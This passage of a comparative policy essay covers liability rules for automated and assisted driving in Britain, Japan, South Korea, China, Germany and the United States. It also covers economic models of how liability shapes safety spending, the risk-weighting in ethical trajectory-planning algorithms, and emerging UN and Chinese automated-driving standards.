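Britain has broken with its own tradition for automated driving. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first and then seeks recourse, and the victim doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer must also compensate an injured person in the driving seat, who under German law would generally have to pursue the manufacturer. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* warns that recourse may be costly, partly because Britain has no uniform rule on how firms must store and disclose driving data.

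The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but must still insure it and take over when it properly signals them to.

In case A, a British pedestrian would therefore collect $1 million from the insurer, as she would in Germany. The parked van makes her claim less certain, because the 2018 act applies only if the automated car "caused" the accident. A court would have to decide whether a car that could not have stopped in time caused the accident.

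Case B is more revealing because nearly all of the difference between Britain and Florida comes from how much insurance a driver must buy. Britain, much like Florida, applies ordinary fault liability to driver assistance, so the pedestrian has to prove that the driver was careless. But Britain's compulsory motor insurance has no upper limit for injuries to other people, so once she proves that he wasn't watching the road, his insurer pays the full $1 million. In Florida, the same proof leaves her side with $970,000 of the loss.

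Japan's main law on traffic injuries dates from 1955 and is partly based on the German model. It makes the "operator", usually the car's owner, liable for injuries. The operator can avoid liability only by proving that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. If a lawfully parked van hid a blameless pedestrian, for example, the operator would struggle to prove that anyone else was at fault. The law therefore comes close to strict liability, though it does not use the term. A government study group concluded in 2018 that this system should continue for automated cars, with insurers seeking reimbursement from manufacturers.

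Japan created a category for driverless services called specified automated operation. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* explains that the service provider must monitor the vehicles remotely, respond to emergencies and take primary legal responsibility for accidents.

South Korea's rule on traffic injuries follows Japan's closely, including the three things an operator must prove. In 2020, parliament amended it for automated cars. The insurer still pays the victim first, but the law now expressly allows the insurer to recover the money from whoever is responsible for a defect. The law also requires automated cars to carry a recorder and provides for a public committee to investigate their accidents. The committee addresses the cost of proving a software defect, which is still a problem for German and British insurers.

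| Case A | First to pay | What the victim must prove | Help with recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car's insurer | That the automated car caused the accident | A statutory right to recover |
| Japan | The operator's insurers | That the car's operation injured her | General law |
| South Korea | The operator's insurers | That the car's operation injured her | A statutory right, a mandatory recorder and a public investigation |

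Cultural similarity is a poor predictor of these results. Britain's rules for automated cars are now closer to Germany's than to those of the United States. Japan's and South Korea's rules are similar, as one would expect if culture explained them, but they also resemble Germany's, and South Korean legislators could copy the Japanese statute. China starts from a similar principle, that the car's side normally compensates a blameless pedestrian, but it gives the police a larger role and has not settled who counts as "the car's side".

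*Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* groups Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Tennessee as places where the manufacturer or operator is liable for highly automated driving. The group is too broad, because a German victim normally collects from the keeper's insurer, and the manufacturer pays only if a claim against it succeeds. Still, it would be hard to find a regulatory culture that these six places share and their neighbours lack.

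Kagan's theory fits Britain better than the common-law label does, because it distinguishes British courts from American ones. Kagan and Axelrad describe British judges as more uniform and predictable, and American civil juries as a reason why skilful advocacy matters so much in the United States. That difference would help to explain why British legislators were willing to replace lawsuits by victims with claims on insurers, though it would not have been enough to predict that they would do so.

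### Rival explanations

Legal tradition explains some of the pattern. Germany, Japan, South Korea and China have civil codes and start from a rule about the car or its operator, whereas Britain and the United States start from the driver's negligence. Vogel and his critics agree that old "legal origins" cannot explain fast-changing safety standards. That objection has less force here because the German and Japanese rules on traffic injuries have kept their basic form for generations. But Britain changed course in 2018 despite its legal tradition, and tradition does not explain why a maker in the worked example owes $330,000 in Florida and $732,000 in California.

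How much victims need to sue may depend on their health and social insurance. Kagan and Axelrad report that in the 1970s and 1980s, asbestos diseases were five to ten times as common among Dutch workers as among American ones. Dutch workers could sue their employers, but they filed fewer than ten cases between 1981 and 1991 because a public programme compensated them. Americans had filed about 200,000 claims by 1992. An American pedestrian with large hospital bills and no wages is in a similar position to those American workers. New Zealand, which belongs to the same legal family as Britain and the United States, has gone furthest in replacing lawsuits with public compensation. Its accident scheme pays for injuries regardless of fault and bars most lawsuits over them.

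Social insurance does not explain the German rule, however. A country has less need to make a car's keeper strictly liable when health insurers already pay for victims' treatment, yet Germany has both. One reason is that German health insurers use this liability to recover what they paid. Public insurance can therefore reduce the number of lawsuits by victims without reducing what motorists pay.

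Industrial policy is a plausible influence wherever a government wants its own companies to succeed. Germany, Japan and South Korea all have large carmakers, and all three make the keeper or operator pay first, which spares the maker many direct claims. But Germany's rule is older than its mass car industry, so this explanation fits Germany poorly. It is more plausible for recent decisions, such as Japan's choice to keep its system for automated cars or the lenient Chinese AI rules that Zhang describes.

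Short-term politics matters most for laws that nearly passed. The EU's AI Liability Directive and Florida's bill to protect the makers of driving systems both failed, but a few votes or a different Commission might have produced the opposite result, so neither failure shows a deep national attitude.

On the evidence so far, culture in Kagan's sense explains well who establishes the facts after a crash: lawyers in Florida, judges in Germany and the police in China. It explains much less well who ends up with the loss. If the jury's division of fault in Benavides applied everywhere, someone proved a defect and every driver had ample insurance, the maker would finally bear about a third of the loss in Florida, California, Germany and China. In the worked example, the maker pays more than that in California because the driver has no money, while in Germany it can recover the excess because the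 driver's side has the money to pay.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Raising a state's minimum insurance cover to European levels would be one test of whether regulatory culture explains why American victims sue carmakers. If they sue mainly because compulsory cover is low, claims over driver assistance should fall. If they sue because they distrust officials and large companies, the claims should continue even when the driver's insurer can pay in full.

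Comparing different kinds of harm offers another test. Health insurance pays for a broken leg but not for savings that a software agent has lost. If public health cover explains why Europeans sue less, the gap between Europe and the United States should shrink for pure economic loss, whereas it should remain if legal style is the cause. If industrial policy is the explanation, each government should be most lenient where its own companies lead, whatever the type of harm.

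In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving. These will also provide evidence, since countries can enforce the same technical requirements through type approval or self-certification. If countries' rules became similar but their enforcement stayed different, that would support Kagan. If enforcement also grew more alike, borrowing and trade would look more important than habit.

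Researchers could usefully repeat Kagan's method with a company that runs the same driverless car in several countries. One of the original case studies followed Ford as it sought air pollution permits for car plants in Germany and the United States. The American permits took far longer and involved more legal conflict, but Kagan and Axelrad report that Ford had to install similar pollution and odour controls in both countries. The American controls were somewhat tighter, and Ford may have done more about odours in Minnesota than in Cologne.

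## How does a liability rule change what a firm builds?

Ford ended up with similar pollution controls in Germany and the United States despite very different legal procedures, so different laws do not always lead to different products. Economists have a simple model of when they do. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi laid the groundwork in 1970, and the economist Steven Shavell later gave it much of its mathematical form. In this model, a firm that expects to pay damages for crashes will spend money on preventing them until further prevention would cost more than it saves.

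### The accident model

Suppose a firm spends x on safety for each car. Spending more lowers p(x), the chance that the car causes a serious crash during its life. A crash does harm H, and the firm expects to pay a share s of it. The firm picks the x that minimises

x + s · p(x) · H

Society bears the whole harm, whoever pays, so the best x for society minimises this sum when s is 1. Suppose H is $2 million and the firm can choose from three designs.

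| Safety spending per car | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $4,000 | 0.6% | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| $9,000 | 0.4% | $8,000 | $17,000 |

The $4,000 design is best. The most expensive design prevents more crashes, but its extra $5,000 saves only $4,000 of harm.

The firm will choose the best design only if s, the multiple of the harm that it has to pay, is between 0.5 and 1.25. The first $4,000 of spending prevents $8,000 of harm, so it pays for itself only if the firm would otherwise pay at least half of that harm. The next $5,000 prevents $4,000 of harm, so the firm gains from spending it only if it would otherwise pay more than 1.25 times the harm.

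Benavides v. Tesla gives two values for s. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, and with punitive damages the company owed about 1.9 times the plaintiffs' losses. The table also includes California's rule, under which the maker owed 73% of the loss in case B of the standard crash.

| Share of harm the firm pays | Firm's cost at $0 | At $4,000 | At $9,000 | Firm spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
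| 0.33 (Tesla's share of fault) | $6,600 | $7,960 | $11,640 | $0 |
| 0.73 (California's rule) | $14,600 | $12,760 | $14,840 | $4,000 |
| 1.9 (with punitive damages) | $38,000 | $26,800 | $24,200 | $9,000 |

In this example, compensation at Tesla's share of fault deters too little and the full verdict deters too much. But s depends on what the firm pays on average across all its crashes, including those after which the victim never sues, loses or settles cheaply. If the firm paid 1.9 times the harm after half of its crashes and nothing after the rest, s would be 0.95 and it would choose the best design. If it paid that much after only a quarter of them, s would be 0.475 and it would spend nothing. Economists usually defend punitive damages on this ground, that large awards make up for the crashes after which a firm pays too little. The argument weakens the claim that an award like the one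 in Benavides must make carmakers too cautious. Nobody outside the companies can work out the average, because most settlements are confidential.

The formula describes strict liability. Under a fault or defect rule, a firm owes nothing once its design meets the legal standard. If courts accept the $4,000 design, a firm with a one-third share can spend $4,000 and owe no damages, or spend nothing and expect to pay $6,600. It will choose the safer design. A well-chosen legal standard can therefore make up for a low share.

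This result depends on how courts treat causation. The missing safety feature would have prevented only four in ten of the cheapest car's crashes. If courts could reliably identify the other six in ten and excuse the firm for them, its expected damages would fall to about $2,600, and it would go back to spending nothing on safety.

### What the simple model leaves out

Pedestrians can also prevent crashes by looking before they cross, and drivers by watching the road. Both may take less care if the maker always pays, though fear of injury limits how careless a pedestrian will be. Crash risk also depends on how much people drive, since a car that covers twice the distance has roughly twice as many chances to hit someone. A fault rule does little to discourage extra driving, because a careful party isn't liable for the crashes it causes. As Wagner notes in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*,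 Shavell argued in 1980 that strict liability is superior because it also gives people a reason to drive less.

Some firms cannot pay the full damages a court orders. A start-up with $500,000 and no insurance can pay at most a quarter of the $2 million harm, so s cannot exceed 0.25. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence of this problem from studies of environmental damage, and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research.

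Insurance encourages safer design only if the insurer can judge how safe a design is. An insurer that could do so for the three cars would charge at least $20,000 to cover the cheapest and $12,000 for the next, so the start-up would save $8,000 in premiums by spending $4,000 on safety. An insurer that could not tell the cars apart would charge the same for each, and the start-up would have no financial reason to improve its car. The same difficulty arises in Germany, where the motor insurer pays first and the maker's costs depend on how much the insurer then recovers from it. Insurers can also influence design directly. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

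Even without liability, makers have a reason to protect their customers, who will pay more for a car that keeps them safe. Customers have less reason to pay for a pedestrian's safety, so Trout finds that liability makes more difference when the victim is a stranger than when the victim is a customer. A bad reputation can still reduce a maker's sales, and a regulator can take away its permits. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send makers and operators notices of violations by driverless cars, and these notices inform permit decisions, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

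Firms can also pass liability costs on through their prices. They may still have reason to invest in safety, because a maker with a safer car has less liability to cover and can undercut its rivals. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models companies that build products on another firm's AI, describes a case in which the AI provider raises its fees and nobody spends more on safety. In the same model, liability reduces profits that could have paid for safety work, and this loss outweighs the direct incentive when extra safety spending does little to reduce the cost of accidents.

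### Models made for automated vehicles

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines roads on which every car drives itself. Two cars collide, and each owner loses $25,000. Under strict manufacturer liability, the maker of each car compensates the owner of the other. Each maker charges its own customers a fee per mile to cover the expected cost. An owner therefore receives $25,000 after a crash but pays the equivalent in fees, which leaves her where she would have been without liability.

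In Shavell's example, a crash costs society $50,000, but each owner treats it as costing half that. A $1,000 safety improvement that would prevent an expected 0.025 crashes would save society $1,250 but the owner only $625, so she would not buy it. Makers in this model build what their customers want, so the cars are too dangerous. People also travel too much.

Shavell recommends that makers or owners pay the damages to the state. If a crash did $25,000 of damage to each of two cars, each owner would bear her own loss and, directly or through fees, another $25,000 for the harm to the other car, so she would face the full cost of the crash. A fault rule could also lead to safe cars if courts knew how safe a car should be, but Shavell doubts that they could decide, for example, whether sensors ought to detect black ice. Even if they could, people would still travel too much under a fault rule.

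This result holds only when two cars collide. A pedestrian has no car, so no manufacturer pays anyone else on her behalf. In the standard crash, ordinary strict liability would already make the manufacturer pay the full $1 million, so s is 1. Sending the money to the state instead would not strengthen the manufacturer's incentive, and the pedestrian would have to rely on her own insurance.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) also object, in *Liability for robots II*, that a victim who receives nothing has no reason to sue. They propose manufacturer residual liability, under which a careless operator pays for the harm and a careless victim bears her own loss. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays, even if the machine had no defect. Under this rule, the pedestrian hidden by a parked van would collect $1 million from the manufacturer, whereas in Florida she might get nothing.

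When everyone else has been careful, the maker in this model chooses its research spending r to minimise

r + (wz / r) · p · L

Here w and z measure how much the operator and the victim do, such as miles driven and miles walked, p reflects the care they take, and L is the loss in an accident. More research makes accidents rarer, and the maker bears their full cost, so it spends the socially best amount on research. The maker can limit use by charging operators per mile or per operation. It also has reason to build in recorders, because proof that an operator was careless would free it from paying.

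The proposal works less well for driver assistance. In case B the driver was careless, so he would owe the money and residual liability would cost the maker nothing. In the model this hardly matters, because the threat of paying makes operators careful, but McGee took his eyes off the road even with 23 strikeouts on his record. A maker that could blame such drivers would have little reason to restrict where its system works or to check that drivers are watching, unless ordinary product liability also applied.

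*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) examines the long period in which people and automated cars share the road. The maker first chooses how good its sensors are, and human drivers respond. In their simulation, makers fit better sensors as automated cars become more common, and people take advantage by driving less carefully around them. Once automated cars exceed about 70% of traffic, makers start to economise on sensors, but total crashes fall throughout.

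Di and colleagues recommend comparative fault, with lawmakers setting the terms according to how they expect drivers and makers to react. They also favour subsidies for sensors. In their model, separate lanes for automated cars increase crashes when these cars make up less than 60% of traffic, because makers that no longer have to worry about human drivers fit worse sensors. The 60% figure depends on cost curves that the researchers chose, and the model is only loosely tied to real driving. To estimate a crash rate, they count each of Waymo's 9,359 disengagements, when a human had to intervene, as one encounter with another road user.

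The three models disagree largely because they study different crashes. Shavell models crashes between driverless cars, Guerra and colleagues assume an operator with some control, and Di and colleagues put human drivers in the other cars. A legislature that adopted any of these rules for all crashes would be applying it to cases the model leaves out.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without a lawsuit. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes for AI, modelled on those that protect customers when financial firms fail. The schemes would pay when a lawsuit had little chance, perhaps because nobody could have foreseen what the system did or because the case would cost too much to bring. The industry would provide at least part of the money, and ordinary liability would continue alongside the schemes.

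How a fund affects design depends on how it raises its money. Suppose it replaced liability in the worked example and charged every maker the same levy per car. No maker could reduce its levy by building a safer car, so each would spend nothing on safety. If the levy matched the expected harm from each design, makers would choose the $4,000 design, as they would under full strict liability. But setting that levy would require knowing how dangerous each design was, and a new model has no crash record.

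A fund that replaced lawsuits, as New Zealand's accident scheme largely does, would also end the discovery that revealed McGee's strikeouts. Bloomberg Law's *INSIGHT* nevertheless argues for replacing tort law with a new system of manufacturer responsibility once automated cars dominate the roads. It cites workers' compensation, which replaced lawsuits against employers and which hardly anyone now wants to abandon. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's narrower fund would keep the lawsuits and still help the pedestrian behind the parked van.

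### Has liability changed real cars?

Level 3 systems ought to provide good evidence, because they let the driver look away, which weakens the maker's argument that the driver was to blame. Several carmakers have recently withdrawn or shelved such systems. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, the first in the United States, reached customers in late 2023, and the company suspended it in January 2026, as Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW then dropped its system from the 7 Series. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready but never put it on sale.

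Greenberg Traurig asserts that some carmakers retreated "precisely because of this liability risk", but offers no evidence. S&P Global (2026) also says liability is why Level 3 has developed differently from advanced driver assistance, arguing that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. That argument is too simple for Germany, where the keeper's insurer pays the victim first.

The reported reasons are mostly commercial. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Its system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways with separated lanes, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The American version of Drive Pilot required a $2,500 annual subscription and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off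 driving, for now*. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026) reports that an executive at the parts supplier Bosch doubted Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

Liability could still be part of those costs. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes carmakers' retreat from L3 mainly to narrow use and high cost, but adds that taking over responsibility from the driver forces a maker to spend more on testing and backup systems. Fear of lawsuits might also explain why a maker confined its system to slow traffic, which left customers little reason to buy it. Without internal company documents, nobody can tell how much of that restriction came from fear of lawsuits and how much from ordinary engineering caution.

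The geography doesn't favour the liability explanation either. Mercedes withdrew in the United States, where juries can award punitive damages, but BMW withdrew in Germany, where courts can't. General Motors, based in the country with the largest verdicts, plans to introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to its best-selling large vehicles (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) called makers' fear of liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment, but driverless taxis have since spread to several American cities under much the same tort law.

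Research on other products is inconclusive. Trout summarises studies finding that liability sometimes encourages innovation and sometimes discourages it, and that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. The better-documented design changes in cars came from direct orders, such as Germany's requirement for a data recorder, or from regulatory pressure, such as the Autopilot recall.

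Some manufacturers have volunteered to pay for losses. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses in China that occur while its cars park themselves, The Standard's *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China* reports. In InsideEVs's translation of the announcement, the promise covers only losses for which the vehicle is legally responsible. In June 2026 BYD extended the coverage to its driver assistance for city streets, according to China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026). The newer promise lasts one year and covers users' direct losses if they followed the system's rules.

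In the accident model, such a promise raises s above what the law requires. Buyers can also take it as a sign of quality, because a maker of dangerous cars would find it expensive to keep. At full cover, the cheapest design in the worked example would cost its maker $20,000 a car in expected payments, compared with $12,000 for the next. But BYD may have made its promises because its systems were already good enough, or because parking accidents cost little, so the promises are weak evidence that accepting liability changed the design. The city promise probably wouldn't help in case B either, since a driver who isn't watching the road is unlikely to be following the system's rules.

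## How does driving software decide who is put at risk?

However much a firm spends on safety, its engineers still have to give numbers to the car's planner, the part of the driving software that sets the car's path and speed. Several times a second, the planner compares the paths the car could take over the next few seconds and picks one. Each path exposes the people nearby to slightly different dangers, so the rule for comparing paths also allocates risk among them.

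Makers rarely publish these rules, but Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published a detailed design in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* and released their code.

### How does a planner score a path?

For each path, this planner works out a risk for every road user:

R = p · H

Here p is the chance of a collision, and H is the harm it would do to that person, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst. A neural network predicts where the other road users are likely to move, which gives p. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate H from American crash records. It depends heavily on how much the collision would change the person's speed. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

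Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose an 1,800-kilogram car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 20, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by about 1.4, so nearly all the harm falls on the cyclist.

A car that took no risk would never move, so the planner sets a maximum acceptable risk. Among the paths within that limit, it picks the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, delay and discomfort. If every path exceeds the limit, it picks the one with the least risk, regardless of delay or discomfort.

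The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B · (J_B − J_R) + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B, overall risk | The average risk across all road users |
| J_E, equality | The average difference in risk between any two of them |
| J_M, the worst-off | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer on this path, however unlikely |
| J_R, responsibility | A discount on the risk of people who help to create the danger |

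The weights w determine how much each principle counts. The discount for responsibility is each person's risk multiplied by a number r, which is 0 for someone who did nothing to cause the danger and is always below 1. The formula in the 2022 paper adds these discounts but averages the risks in J_B. Taken literally, that could reward the planner for endangering a rule-breaker, which Geisslinger and colleagues expressly want to avoid. The discounts need averaging too, as in the example below.

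### Passing the cyclist

A self-driving car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, and another car is coming the other way. The self-driving car can pass the cyclist one metre away, cross the centre line to pass two metres away, or wait. The invented figures below give each person's risk in millionths, which is the chance of a crash multiplied by its harm. In the close pass, the car has an 18-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5, so the cyclist's risk is 9. In the wide pass, a head-on crash has a 5-in-a-million chance and a harm of 0.8 for both the passenger and the oncoming driver. Waiting carries a small risk that someone runs into the car from behind.

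| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Wide pass | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Waiting also costs time, and the engineers have to express that on the same scale as risk. Three sets of weights lead to three different paths:

| What counts | Close pass | Wide pass | Wait | The car will |
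|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk; the delay costs 4 | **3.0** | 3.3 | 4.7 | Pass close |
| Average risk and equality; the delay costs 4 | 9.0 | **4.7** | 5.3 | Pass wide |
| Average risk and equality; the delay costs 2 | 9.0 | 4.7 | **3.3** | Wait |

A planner that protected only its own passenger would also choose the close pass, so the cyclist couldn't tell from one pass whether the planner was favoring its passenger or impartially keeping the average risk down.

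Concern for the worst-off can conflict with equality. A head-on crash does more harm than hitting the cyclist (0.8 against 0.5), so concern for the worst-off favours moving closer to the cyclist, while equality favours moving away. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, mention published criticism that some of the Munich planner's principles can directly oppose each other. The weights settle such conflicts, but the four principles do not determine the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave them open because countries, cultures or individuals may want different ones, and hope that a social consensus will supply them. The Moral Machine, a large online survey of crash dilemmas, suggests that such preferences do vary between countries.

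The responsibility term has a counterpart in liability law. If the cyclist is riding at night without lights and the engineers set r at 0.5, the average-risk score falls from 3.0 to 1.5 for the close pass, but only from 3.3 to 3.0 for the wide pass. Comparative fault works similarly, but a court reduces a careless victim's compensation, whereas the planner reduces her safety before any accident. The planner also has far less information than a court. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software cannot tell a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing an attacker. They also assign every motor vehicle some responsibility for the danger its weight creates. They cite strict liability as their model, and the keeper of a German car is liable for much the same reason.

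Traffic law can change the path a planner chooses without changing its weights. German drivers must leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres in town and two metres elsewhere, while Florida requires only three feet, or 0.9 metres. The close pass is therefore legal in Florida but illegal in Germany, so in Germany a planner that considers only average risk and delay takes the wide pass.

### What happened in the simulations?

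Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China. The ethical planner used the ethical cost function with equal weights, the selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the third ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed others to much lower risks, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

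The simulated crashes support this less well. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues plausibly blame errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes, but a model that poorly predicts who gets hurt is a weak basis for sharing risk fairly. The other road users also followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the test left out the responsibility principle.

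Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the automated car's position. When an automated car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in ahead, the planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because the car's path is already planned, but the other driver does not know it is coming. Their own planner therefore estimates the risk of each encounter twice, once from the car's position and once from the other road user's. The second estimate depends on how well that person can predict the car's movements. They ran the planner in 683 scenes under three settings, which minimised the car's risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two.

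Compared with the selfish setting, the average setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. The setting based only on other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in significant danger without making the others consistently much safer than the average setting did. These results are encouraging but narrow, since 547 of the scenes were T-junctions, the other vehicles again did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were.

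That uncertainty affected how the car merged in one scene. It sped up and took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and slowed down and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. A predictable car can therefore travel faster without making anyone worse off. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that China is consulting on blue-green lamps for automated cars. With these lamps, other drivers would at least know that a car is automated.

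Many commercial systems now use large neural networks that learn to drive from examples, so no engineer sets a weight for the cyclist. The car still leaves some gap when it passes her, but the trade-off behind that gap is spread across millions of parameters. An inspector has to check it by measuring how the car behaves, rather than by reading a cost function. In November 2026, a Chinese standards committee published draft guidance on developing and testing such end-to-end systems.

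### Which trade-offs does the law forbid?

In 2017 a German government commission drew up ethical rules for automated driving. Under these rules, when an accident is unavoidable, software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also refused to let software offset one victim against another, though it accepted programming that generally reduces the number of injuries. Those who create the risks of traffic, it said, must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. Germany's 2021 law on Level 4 vehicles made the ban on weighing personal characteristics legally binding.

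The European Commission (2022) included the same ban in its approval rules for driverless vehicles and added that protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting those inside. A planner that counted its passenger's risk twice would break that rule, but counting the cyclist's risk twice would not, at least as the rule is worded. The Commission also asks makers to consider how vulnerable other road users are.

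The bans are easy to satisfy in software, because a planner that never estimates anyone's age cannot weigh it. But the same impact usually injures an 80-year-old more seriously than a 20-year-old, and a planner that ignores age cannot give the older person more room for this reason. Geisslinger and colleagues leave all personal characteristics out of their harm estimate. A car may presumably still slow down near a child because children move unpredictably, since that concerns the probability of a collision, p, and not the value of the child's life.

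Both bans apply only in emergencies, when the car cannot avoid endangering someone. For ordinary driving, the EU rules require appropriate distances and the highest priority for human life, which is too vague to settle which of the three paths past the cyclist a car should take. An expert group that advised the Commission in 2020 addressed ordinary driving more directly. As Geisslinger and colleagues describe its report, the group treated crash dilemmas as extreme cases of everyday risk management and wanted vulnerable road users to have a level of protection similar to everyone else's. Equal protection requires more than equal weights, because a cyclist has no steel shell and a car has to take extra care near her to make her as safe as its passenger. In the Munich simulations, pedestrians and cyclists carried more risk than others even under the ethical planner.

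The United States has no equivalent federal rule. In its 2016 guidance, NHTSA asked makers to consider how their cars resolve ethical conflicts, but it dropped the subject when it replaced the guidance a year later. An American maker can choose how to weigh the risks to different people and may have to defend that choice to a jury. China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on driving automation in July 2025, but such guidelines only advise developers.

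### How good a driver must the car be?

Regulators mostly avoid the question of weights and instead compare the car with a human driver. The global rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 use a "competent and careful human driver" as the standard, a phrase that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes from the draft. This standard is stricter than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or sleepy.

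The version for type-approval countries, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The version that also suits self-certification, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for the parties to a 1998 agreement, which include the United States and China. It does not bind carmakers directly, so the UN vote does not change the rules for cars sold in the United States until that country adopts the text. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and one that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

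Both texts rely on the maker's safety case, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, and neither reduces safety to a single number. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves makers to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which makers would explain how they apply that standard, "accounting for national specificities", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Makers could model a reference driver or specify good behaviour directly. Careful drivers in Naples and Oslo drive differently, so the same wording could produce cars that behave differently. The texts may also change soon, because in November 2026 the United States, China, the EU and four other parties asked for a mandate to amend both, with final drafts due by January 2029.

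China has moved fastest to write the global rules into its own. Its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, came out five weeks after the UN vote and takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the system must be at least as safe as a "qualified and attentive driver". The maker must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and compile a safety file. Inspectors review the file, then confirm the results through track, road and simulation tests. According to the industry ministry, the standard covers all the core technical requirements of the UN text and adds national ones. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with leading the drafting of the UN text's core contents, which would help explain its speed.

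A separate standard, GB 47955-2026, covers driver assistance from 1 January 2027. It applies to systems that keep to one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route, and sets requirements for their functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). This standard matters more to most Chinese motorists because the large majority of automated steering on Chinese roads is still driver assistance.

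Comparing driving software with a human driver reveals little about who bears the remaining risk. Suppose careful human drivers would kill ten people over a certain distance, eight in cars and two on bicycles. An automated fleet that killed one person in a car and three on bicycles over the same distance would be much safer overall but more dangerous for cyclists. The fleet would pass the benchmark if its maker compared only total deaths.

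#### Limits in numbers

The EU's 2022 rules are more specific about some encounters. When another road user cuts into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is how hard the car can brake, ρ is its reaction time (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time that the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, β is 6 metres per second squared. If a vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers and another vehicle cuts in, β is only 2.4, because harder braking would throw them to the floor.

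| Closing speed | Everyone belted | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.94 seconds | 1.90 seconds |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 seconds | 3.63 seconds |

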